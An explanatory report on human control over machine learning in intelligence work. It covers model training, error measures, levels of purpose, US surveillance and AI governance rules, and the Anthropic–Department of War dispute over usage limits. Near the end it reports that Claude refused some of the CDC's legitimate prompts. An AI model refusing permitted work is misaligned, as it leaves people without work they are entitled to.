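# Meaningful human control over machine learning in security and intelligence work

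## What agencies use machine learning for, and what purpose and control mean

Security and intelligence agencies hold more messages, recordings, images and records than their staff could review. Many now use machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from examples, to search, sort and help interpret this material. Meaningful human control over such a system means that people can understand, direct and answer for what it does, not just approve its output. Campaigners first used the phrase about weapons, and such control is now a common demand wherever a state lets software influence serious decisions about people.

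Governments and scholars disagree about how to secure meaningful human control, and much of the disagreement is about purpose, meaning what an agency may use a system or dataset for. One question is whether a government should fix the purpose before it adopts a system or can let it emerge through use. Another is whether fixing the purpose helps anyone stay in control. The answers depend on what these systems do and on what people mean by "purpose", which has several senses.

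### How a model learns from examples

Ordinary software follows instructions written by people. *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy (Robbins, 2021), gives the example of a bank that reports cash deposits above a threshold, such as $10,000. A clerk could apply the same rule by hand and reach the same answer.

A machine-learning model contains no such rule. To build a tool that searches intercepted messages for anything to do with arms smuggling, for example, developers start with training data, perhaps twenty thousand old messages that analysts have already marked "relevant" or "irrelevant". Software turns each message into a long row of numbers, which the model combines into a score between 0 and 1 using adjustable weights. At first the scores are close to random. A training procedure compares the scores for a batch of messages with the analysts' labels,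 makes small changes to the weights to bring the two closer, and moves on to the next batch. After enough rounds, the model gives high scores to messages that resemble the relevant ones, including messages that were not in the training data. The developers then choose a cut-off, say 0.8, above which the tool flags a message for an analyst.

Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a message suspicious. The model instead scores messages using weights. There may be billions of them, so an engineer who inspects them learns very little about why one message scored 0.83 and another 0.41. People still choose and label the training messages, decide what counts as relevant, and set the cut-off score. They make most of these choices before any analyst opens the tool.

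Some models learn without labels. Robbins describes, for example, ThetaRay, an Israeli company whose software looks for unusual bank transactions, which may reveal money-laundering methods that nobody has catalogued yet. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, are the best-known general-purpose models. The same model can translate, summarise and answer questions, although its makers did not specify each task individually.

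A model that learns from examples works badly on material unlike those examples. Segal, a National Security Agency (NSA) researcher quoted in GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, says that a face recognition model trained only on pictures of people with certain hair or skin colours will behave unpredictably on pictures of anyone else.

### What agencies use it for

Agencies have acknowledged some uses of machine learning. Other uses are known only from journalists or from outsiders' inferences, and the source affects how much we can rely on each claim.

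The best-documented use of machine learning is in language work. In his lecture *Maths and MI5*, McCallum (2023), the head of Britain's domestic security service, recalled that hundreds of staff once listened to raw audio and turned it into usable information. MI5 wants to automate as much of that work as possible. It trains its own models to turn speech into searchable text, because commercial products often cannot handle audio from difficult places. In late 2022, Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, deployed a translation tool that covers more than 100 languages, according to *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), a survey by New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reports that the Canadian Security Intelligence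 Service planned to pilot transcription and translation tools in early 2026 and to test a chatbot-style tool that drafts and summarises documents.

Agencies also acknowledge using models to sift data. Much of it is bulk data, which covers many people, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks go "much faster". MI5 runs models over large data streams to pick out violent images. An investigator can then learn whether a prolific contributor to extreme right-wing forums also watches beheading videos, without viewing all the sport that person watches. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its Australian and Canadian counterparts acknowledge using models in cybersecurity to look for patterns of malicious activity on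 networks.

Machine learning can speed up intelligence analysis. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) cites a University of Missouri model that searched satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. The model matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. This was a research result, though, and the targets were fixed and looked much alike.

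The evidence on face and voice matching is mixed. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police has confirmed that it uses face matching on images and videos from investigations, and Canada's passport programme uses face recognition to detect fraud. Voice matching at the NSA is known from reporting. Robbins relays an account in which analysts called the agency's system "Google for voice". The European Union completed a project to identify criminals and terrorists by voice, using social media and lawfully intercepted calls.

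Tools that map networks or score people are less well documented. GCHQ has said that AI can map criminal networks and trace their finances, but not that it uses AI to do so. The FBI reportedly uses language models to check summaries of calls to its tip line for anything important the call-taker missed. Press reports also describe an AI-assisted US review of student visa holders' social media accounts in early 2025. Robbins writes that a model's output can put a person on lists such as terrorist watch lists and no-fly lists, which illustrates the stakes but does not show how many such systems are in use.

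Secondary accounts can easily overstate what a model is used for. Horsley's survey, citing McCallum's lecture, describes AI as helping MI5's analysts assess whether a viewer of extremist videos poses a risk. The lecture describes a slightly different use, in which the model finds the violent images and knowing that someone watches them "can help" in assessing the risk. Anyone can check the output "this video contains a beheading" as a fact, whereas "this viewer is dangerous" is an evaluative output, meaning that it makes a value judgement.

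Other accounts of what agencies do rest on inference. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that agencies can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify intelligence targets. It draws on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches. The group's full report on Britain also relies on assumptions based on other countries' practice and on what the tools can do. A tool's capabilities are weak evidence of how a particular service uses it, though outsiders often have nothing better. ACLU of Florida lists a handful of NSA uses, including monitoring the agency's own analysts, then concedes "that's about all we know".

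Where inspectors with security clearance exist and have examined how agencies use AI, they can provide better evidence than any press statement. Canada's review agency began to establish how departments define and use AI only in October 2025 (Deschamps, 2025, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, the public summary of a classified review, Horsley (2026) reports that New Zealand's two agencies used AI to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or unstructured data for people to analyse. Neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. However, the review covers only two small agencies at an early stage of adopting AI.

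### Counting a model's mistakes

Any tool that flags people or messages will get some of them wrong, and accuracy, the figure usually reported, can hide how serious the errors are. Robbins gives the example of 1,000 people who buy plane tickets to the same destination, 20 of whom are terrorists. A model that clears everyone is 98% accurate, because it is right about 980 people, but it misses all 20 terrorists.

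Two other measures, precision and recall, do better. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. Suppose the model flags ten passengers and nine of them are terrorists. The tenth, an innocent person, is a false positive. Precision is nine out of ten, or 90%. But the model has missed eleven other terrorists, the false negatives, so recall is only nine out of twenty, or 45%.

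Lowering the cut-off catches more terrorists, but it usually catches more innocent people too. The last row of this table extends Robbins's example with invented but plausible numbers.

| What the model does | People flagged | Terrorists among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everyone | 0 | 0 | no flags to judge | 0% | 98% |
| Flags few | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 98.8% |
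| Flags many | 60 | 18 | 30% | 90% | 95.6% |

The model that finds 18 of the 20 terrorists has the worst accuracy of the three and puts 42 innocent travellers under suspicion. Which row is best depends on how much harm a false positive does to the traveller and how much a false negative does to everyone else, and no formula can settle that. McCallum says openly that MI5 considers false positives bad, because they intrude on people and waste scarce staff time, and false negatives worse. A service with that preference has a reason to lower the cut-off, at least until it produces more flags than its staff can check.

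The vocabulary also helps in interpreting official claims. Robbins reports that the British Home Office had a tool that detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos with "99.995% accuracy", and he takes the 99.995% to mean precision. If the Home Office meant accuracy in the strict sense, the figure is much less impressive, because a tool can reach it mostly by classifying harmless videos correctly. How much less impressive depends on the base rate, which is how common propaganda was among the videos the tool examined.

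### Four levels of purpose

If a security service runs the tool described earlier, which searches intercepted messages, someone who asks about its purpose could mean any of four things.

The broadest purpose is the agency's mission. McCallum describes MI5's as dealing with the most serious threats to people's lives and to the country's way of life. Almost any search of intercepted messages could serve a mission that broad, so the mission alone rules out very few searches.

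The agency also needs a legal ground for using the data. A warrant might let the service intercept the messages of one group that it suspects of smuggling arms. Those messages are then subject to purpose limitation, the legal rule that an agency may not freely use data gathered for one stated purpose for another. The legal ground may not cover the technology at all. New Zealand's intelligence statute does not expressly address AI, and Horsley explains in a 2026 review that when an agency needs a warrant for covert surveillance, the warrant authorises the intrusion and not the AI that assists it. On that reading, a warrant does not specify whether an officer reads the messages or a model ranks them first. Training a model is harder to reconcile with purpose limitation. Horsley observes in an earlier survey that machine learning on bulk datasets typically means repurposing data, which conflicts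 with the usual principle that a state collects data for a specific purpose. If the service trains its model on last year's smuggling intercepts, it has put those messages to a second use, even if nobody reads them again.

The system's function is the task it performs, which here is to give high scores to messages that resemble the ones analysts marked as relevant to arms smuggling. This is a technical description that doesn't refer to any suspect or warrant. With a general-purpose model, even the function is hard to state. If the service replaces its search tool with a large language model, the function is more or less whatever task an analyst gives it at the time.

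Finally, each single use of a tool has its own purpose. An analyst may run the tool over one person's messages to decide whether to request closer surveillance, while a colleague runs the same search to choose which messages the translators should take first. The same function can therefore have very different consequences for the person.

A use can meet the requirements at one level and fail at another. An analyst who searches for a former spouse makes an improper single use of a tool whose function has not changed. Or the service might apply the smuggling model to a suspected bomb plot, with a new warrant and within its mission, and get poor results because the function does not fit. Bomb plotters may not write like smugglers. Different people are also responsible for each level. In a parliamentary democracy, legislators typically write the mission and a minister or judge approves the legal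 ground. Developers and buyers decide the function, and the person using the tool is responsible for each single use.

An assurance about one level can therefore leave the others unspecified. The Canadian police, for example, say that they use face matching only on evidence lawfully obtained in an investigation. That describes a legal ground, but not what an officer may do with a match. When Robbins argues that a state must decide what machine learning is for before adopting it, "what it is for" usually refers to the function and the kind of output a model may give.

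### Where "meaningful human control" came from, and what the control is for

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, began calling for meaningful human control in 2013, when the concern was weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 derive the demand from two premises in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control.

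Article 36 wanted control "over individual attacks". Other participants in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons used the phrase "meaningful human control" differently, and its looseness was partly deliberate. Roff treats the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the parties still had to define the concept together. The paper's requirements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, action in time to matter, and people who are accountable. The user should understand, among other things, the purpose the technology is being used for. Purpose was therefore part of the idea of control well before anyone applied the phrase to intelligence databases.

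Philosophers soon gave the phrase a more general meaning. As Robbins summarises it, a 2018 proposal by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven sets two conditions. First, a system's outputs should track human moral reasons. If a model labels someone a terrorist for downloading extremist magazines, its output should change if that person turns out to be writing a thesis on counter-terrorism. Second, each output should be traceable to a person who understands what the system can do and can fairly be blamed for what it does. Robbins's thesis then applied the question of control to counter-terrorism as a whole.

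Cruder terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. For example, the search tool proposes a message for a suspect's file and an analyst accepts or rejects it. With a human on the loop, the tool files messages by itself unless a supervisor who is watching stops it. With a human off the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Robbins's example is a drone that, once launched, finds and kills the person its face recognition identifies as Osama bin Laden.

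The labels overstate how much control humans have. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. When an analyst using a triage tool reads only the flagged messages, there is in effect no human in the loop for the thousands ranked too low to flag, including the false negatives.

People ask for human control over automated systems for at least five reasons, and the right arrangement depends on the reason.

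Safety is the most familiar aim of human control. A person may catch errors that the model makes, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service has this in mind when it says that staff review AI outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. If safety is the aim, testing can show where to put the reviewer. If trials showed that analysts made the search tool's rankings worse, they would do more good checking samples or deciding when to switch the tool on.

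Responsibility requires someone who can answer for a bad result, morally or legally, which software cannot do. Assigning that responsibility clearly matters more here than how well the person spots errors, and the service could reasonably assign it to the official who approved the tool. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba leaned toward this view in remarks that ExecutiveGov reported in 2026, saying that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce for compliance with the law. Accountability in the narrower sense of being able to say why the tool flagged one message and not another might need only a technical explanation, which software can supply.

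Others appeal to dignity, arguing that some decisions wrong a person if a machine makes them, however accurate the machine is. The standard example is killing, where the argument requires a human to make the final decision. Ranking someone's messages probably doesn't offend their dignity, but detaining them because of the ranking might.

A fourth reason is democratic consent, which requires that the people a system affects understand it well enough to agree, object or challenge a result. This is the hardest requirement for secret services to meet. New Zealand's agencies have not signed the government's Algorithm Charter, which commits signatories to being open about their algorithms, consulting the people affected and giving them a way to contest decisions. Horsley accepts that the charter's wording suits bodies that do not work covertly, and finds the agencies' own policies reasonably close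 to its principles. Even so, a person whose messages the search tool has flagged will normally never find out, and so cannot contest the result.

The fifth reason is institutional stability. Having a person visibly involved can sustain public trust in an agency even when it does not improve any decisions, much as a safety driver might reassure pedestrians about a self-driving car that rarely needs one. The appearance of control is enough for this purpose, so an analyst who clicks "approve" on several hundred flagged messages a day could provide it without understanding or directing anything the tool does.

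## How the United States sets and limits purposes

American rules limit the purposes of intelligence work in three ways. Some list the aims an agency may pursue and rule out all others. Some forbid particular uses. Others permit a use but attach extra duties, such as testing, because mistakes could do serious harm. Presidents and Congress have mostly applied the first kind of rule to data and the other two to AI, so an AI system that uses intelligence data can be subject to all three.

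### Permitted aims for signals intelligence

Signals intelligence is information that agencies extract from communications and other electronic signals. President Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) allows agencies to collect it only in pursuit of at least one of twelve legitimate objectives. Some objectives are fairly narrow, such as protecting against terrorism and hostage-taking. Others are nearly as broad as an agency's mission, such as understanding foreign governments' capabilities, intentions and activities, or understanding transnational threats that include climate change, public health risks and political instability.

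The order also bars agencies from collecting signals intelligence to suppress dissent, legitimate privacy interests or the right to a lawyer, or to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, gender or religion. It does not allow them to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage.

Aims this broad would rule out little by themselves, so the order requires several steps before an agency can intercept anything. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the American intelligence community, sets its priorities. A civil liberties officer in the Director's office must assess whether each priority serves a listed objective, whether it is likely to lead to collection for a forbidden aim, and whether officials properly considered people's privacy when they set it. If the Director disagrees with the officer, the Director must show the President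 both views. Before collecting anything, an agency must determine that the particular collection is necessary for one of these priorities. It must also consider less intrusive sources and tailor the collection as closely as feasible.

For the arms-smuggling search tool, the objective might be protecting against transnational crime, the priority might be arms shipments to one militia, and the collection might cover a single broker's phone. Each step narrows the legal grounds for using the data but, as with New Zealand's warrants, none restricts the system's function.

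The rules for bulk data are stricter. An agency may collect in bulk only if it cannot reasonably get the information through targeted collection, and it may use the results for only six aims: countering terrorism, espionage and sabotage, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied personnel, and transnational crime. An agency may use targeted collection for general study of a foreign government's intentions, but it may not search bulk data for that purpose.

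Training a model fits these lists awkwardly. The twelfth objective allows collection that advances "collection or operational capabilities" in support of another objective, which could arguably cover gathering messages as training data. The list for bulk data omits that objective, but an agency could argue that teaching a model to recognise terrorist messages itself protects against terrorism. The order also lets staff use personal information for authorised testing and development before anyone has decided whether to keep it. A generous reading of these provisions would permit a lot of training.

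The President can add objectives to either list without Congress's approval. The Director must publish the additions unless the President determines that doing so would put national security at risk, so outsiders cannot be certain that the public lists are complete. In its *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, checked the rules that agencies wrote to carry out the order, but not what analysts search for.

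### Certifications under Section 702

Congress used the same method in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but gave a court a role. The section, enacted in 2008, allowed agencies to target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each target, and to compel communications companies to help. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification and attached rules for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep and share, and for searching the results. They submitted these documents to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court either approved the certification for up to a year or ordered them to fix its shortcomings.

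Each certification sets the purpose by specifying a category of foreign intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) reports that the court renewed certifications in March 2025 for international terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments. A month later, the court approved a new one, which ODNI describes as countering the international production, distribution or financing of illicit drugs. That addition required legislation, a certification by two senior officials and a judge's approval, whereas the President alone can add an objective to Executive Order 14086.

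A category controls what agencies may collect, and separate rules control what they do with it afterwards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) shows this division. The NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center each have their own rules for handling material, which apply across all three renewed categories. The statute also allowed agencies to search the material to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, whether or not the search related to the category. A message could therefore lawfully be collected to learn about a foreign government and then used for the quite different purpose of checking a visitor.

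Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, though surveillance can continue under existing court approvals until they end. Lawmakers and their aides have said the court gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026, which would allow collection until about March 2027. After that, unless Congress passes a new law, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In mid-July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry to act.

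Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the certifications worked. Senator Wyden (2026) told colleagues that a secret opinion the court issued on 17 March describes "serious abuses" of Section 702 that affect Americans' rights. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government had still not declassified the opinion by late September, almost two weeks after a statutory deadline. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether agencies collected material outside the approved categories or collected it properly and then searched it improperly. A tighter list of purposes might help prevent improper collection but would do little about improper searches. PCLOB staff report that outside advisers must now take part in every annual certification case, so the court at least hears more than the government's side.

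### Forbidden uses and extra duties in the 2024 framework

Rules about which aims are permitted leave the tool itself largely unregulated. In October 2024 the Biden administration tried to fill that gap with a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, and a companion White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covered AI in national security systems, broadly the systems that the military and intelligence agencies rely on. Neither document is still in force, but the framework shows in detail how rules can forbid some uses of AI and attach extra duties to others.

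Three of the framework's nine prohibitions concerned officials' aims. Officials could not use AI to profile or track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, disability or religion.

Two more prohibitions ruled out particular functions, almost regardless of the aim. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of staff who had consented. They also could not use it to infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone, such as a face or a voice.

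The other four limited how far people could rely on a model. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status or entry to the country. Agencies could not circulate analysis based solely on AI without warning readers. Using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike required rigorous testing and oversight by trained people responsible for the estimates. A human had to remain in the loop for the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

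Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. A rule against tracking people "based solely on" protected activity did not obviously cover a model that combined attendance at protests with travel records. A rule against unlawfully disadvantaging someone banned only what was already illegal. The limits on functions added more to existing law, because an officer with a proper warrant and a legitimate aim could still breach them.

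Other uses were allowed but classed as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to safety, privacy and civil rights. The framework presumed that AI use was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of certain activities. One was classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist, where this could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or ability to enter the country. Others included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, determining someone's immigration classification, handling dangerous biological or nuclear materials, and deploying malicious software that could spread by itself. Agency heads were to add categories as needed.

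The same activity could appear on both the high-impact and prohibited lists, depending on how much the AI did. Using a model to influence an immigration decision was high-impact, but letting it make the final decision was prohibited. The name of a task, such as "immigration screening", therefore indicates little about human control unless a rule also specifies what people must do with the model's output.

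Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write an assessment stating the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, and showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to examine whether the data were good enough for that purpose and document how the system might fail. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the system.

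The agency had to test the system in a realistic setting. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it for its intended purpose. The agency had to look for significant differences in accuracy or precision between demographic groups. It also had to train operators in the system's limits, take steps against automation bias, establish who was accountable for decisions, and create a way to take difficult cases to senior leaders. Monitoring and periodic human review continued after launch.

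An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these duties for renewable periods of up to a year. The officer had to state in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency had to notify the head of the department and the President's national security adviser of each waiver within three days. The public would see only yearly totals. The framework gave nobody a similar power to waive the nine prohibitions.

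Agencies still largely checked themselves. The independent reviewer could be another official of the same agency, and the framework gave no one outside government a right to enforce it. A person whom a model had wrongly classed as a suspected terrorist could not sue the agency under the framework for skipping the assessment. The framework did require someone to record a purpose before use, so an inspector could later compare the system's actual use with that statement.

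### What replaced it

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, a little over a year after agencies had to start complying with the framework. It rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on any natural reading includes the framework. The memorandum does not change the permitted aims in Executive Order 14086.

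The new policy has four pillars. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must find missions where AI would make them more effective, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to staff "without delay". Under the adaptation pillar, they should use commercial or open-source products where possible and choose ones that suit their intended use. Agencies should then share the technologies they customise or build, so that these can support several missions. Sharing makes it harder to give a tool one fixed purpose, because each agency that receives it may use it for something different.

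Assurance concerns the quality of the system. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. Suppliers must not be able to switch it off or substantially alter it without the government's approval. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct them, and steerability as the ability to shape its behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Both are important for directing a system, but neither ensures that its objectives are good, so a steerable watch-list model could still serve a purpose that nobody should have approved.

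The accountability pillar contains the main prohibitions. It bars agencies from building or using AI to censor, spread ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations and for protecting civil liberties at every level of command.

The surveillance ban depends almost entirely on other law. If a statute, a court order or Executive Order 14086 permits an agency to collect and search certain messages, the ban does not stop a model from searching them. It presumably also covers surveillance that breaks an agency's internal rules, since it applies to "unauthorized" activity. It has no equivalent of the earlier limits on inferring emotions or religion, which applied even to data an agency held lawfully. The terms "censor" and "ideological bias" might prohibit more than existing law does, but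 the memorandum does not define them.

The memorandum left much of the detail to later documents, with deadlines of 90 and 120 days. The Secretary of War (this administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) shares several of the tasks with the Director of National Intelligence.

| Due in 2026 | Responsible | Document or task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Secretary of War | Update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons |
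| 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | Policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements |
| 3 September | No official named | Classified annex on sensitive issues |
| 3 October | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War, with others | Faster procurement, a training curriculum and shared exchanges of data and models |
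| 3 October | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | Joint strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing |

The governance policy matters most for setting and limiting purposes, because a new list of high-impact uses or a new duty to assess a system before using it would most naturally go there. Under the memorandum, the policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Once it is issued, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies must align their own policies with it and review them every year. However, the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the governance policy, and it calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". The public may therefore not see the documents that determine what an agency must now do before it switches on a model.

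### A watch-list model under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency wants a model that scores each foreign traveller from 0 to 1 and proposes everyone above 0.8 for a terrorist watch list. An analyst would make the final decision. The model's output is evaluative because it amounts to the judgement "probably a terrorist".

Agencies could fairly easily establish the legal ground for the data under either president's policy. Protecting against terrorism is a permitted aim even for bulk data, and Section 702 allowed agencies to vet foreign travellers. But knowing that an aim is permitted would not help anyone decide whether scoring people is a sensible way to pursue it.

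Under the 2024 framework, the model would almost certainly count as high-impact, because a tool that determines whom the analyst considers surely has a significant influence on the list. The agency might argue in response that the score only puts cases in order for the analyst. The table compares what the framework and NSPM-11 itself would each require the agency to settle before use, not counting any duties that later policies add.

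| Question | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | The agency writes down the intended purpose and expected benefit | The model must suit its intended use, but no written assessment is necessary |
| Is a model the best method? | The agency must show that it beats the alternatives | No such requirement |
| Does it work? | The agency tests it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, gets an independent evaluation | The agency tests it, using standard methods that officials were still to write |
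| Does it treat groups differently? | The agency checks for significant disparities | A general duty to respect civil liberties, and a ban on ideological bias |
| Who answers for it? | The agency sets out who is accountable for decisions that use it | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Can the agency skip a step? | Yes, with a written waiver | No waiver procedure, since there are no equivalent steps |

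Neither document sets the cut-off, which is the most consequential number. In the plane-ticket example, the low cut-off that caught 18 of 20 terrorists also flagged 42 innocent people. The framework would have required the agency to measure such errors and weigh them against the benefits, but it set no maximum. An agency that placed a very high value on catching each additional terrorist could have completed the assessment and kept the low cut-off, though it would have had to give reasons that a later reviewer could dispute.

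The difference grows when another agency borrows the model. If immigration officials wanted to use the watch-list scores to choose whom to interview at the border, the framework would have required them to review the new use and, if it was high-impact, to assess and test the model for that purpose. NSPM-11 directs agencies to set up exchanges of data and models for shared missions, and it does not itself require a new assessment each time the purpose changes. It does require compliance with privacy law, which should stop a plainly unlawful transfer. But an agency could lawfully receive a model that performs badly at its new task and use it until testing or a complaint revealed the problem.

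### The administration's reasons and its critics

The Trump administration's NSPM-11 accuses earlier administrations of slowing AI adoption through "undue bureaucracy" and making agencies dangerously dependent on single suppliers, while rivals used AI with little regard for oversight. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view inside the White House that security agencies are too slow to adopt the best models.

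The administration also has a theory of control, in which elected leaders direct commanders and agency heads, who direct everyone else. Responsibility is therefore already assigned, and new officers and forms add little. This is a reasonable answer to the demand that someone be accountable for a system, but it is less convincing as a way to ensure that anyone understands the system. An agency head can accept responsibility for a watch list without knowing how often the model is wrong, and the framework's assessment was one way to make sure that somebody found out. Neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet names a system that the framework delayed, so it is difficult to say how much delay the old duties caused.

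The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects to the loss of the framework's prohibitions, list of high-impact uses and minimum practices. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to laws on the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. A memorandum cannot take those protections away, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to carry it out consistently with the law. The narrower wording could still affect whom officials consider when they check a model for harm.

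Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, are less alarmed than EPIC in their separate assessments of the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change because both presidents' policies keep humans responsible for what AI does. Horowitz worries about whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

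These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz compares the two policies' principles, which are close, while EPIC compares their procedures. The text of NSPM-11 supports EPIC's complaint, since it has no list of high-impact uses and does not require an assessment of purpose. The governance policy could restore both.

It could not easily settle who should decide what is lawful under a ban on unlawful surveillance. That question most concerns Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and who lists four candidates: the laboratory that built the model, the executive branch, the courts and Congress. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contractual limits on domestic surveillance had already exposed the problem. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban into statute, so that the agencies it restrains do not have to decide alone what is lawful.

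## Whether AI suppliers may restrict what agencies do

AI companies have no official role in deciding what intelligence agencies may do. But they build the models and write the customers' terms, some of which forbid lawful uses. In 2026, two such terms led to litigation between the Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What a supplier can control

A supplier can limit what customers do with a general-purpose model in several ways. It can forbid certain uses in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of the contract, and it can train the model to refuse certain requests. If it hosts the model, it can monitor requests, block some of them and close a customer's account. It also decides how the next version will behave.

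Several of these methods stop working once a model runs on a classified network that the supplier cannot access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this situation for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security customers.

| Method | When the supplier hosts the model | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
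|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A contract term that the supplier can back with monitoring | A contract term only, because Anthropic cannot see prompts or enforce the policy technically |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Still part of the model, though Anthropic tailors it to government work |
| Live safeguards | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and cannot intervene |
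| Hosting | The supplier can cut off access | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |
| Updates | The supplier replaces the model when it likes | Anthropic must supply a whole new model, which the Department and cloud providers test before approving it |

Trained refusals survive best, but they are a blunt way to limit what a model is used for. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help adapt the model to the agency's work. Refusals also depend on what the model can detect. A model that summarises one person's messages usually can't detect whether the analyst has a warrant, or whether the agency is making the same request about a million other people. A ban on mass surveillance must therefore rely mainly on the contract, and the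 supplier cannot check whether the agency is complying with it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were in place when the Department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

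That autumn, the Department wanted Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and, in surveillance, might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

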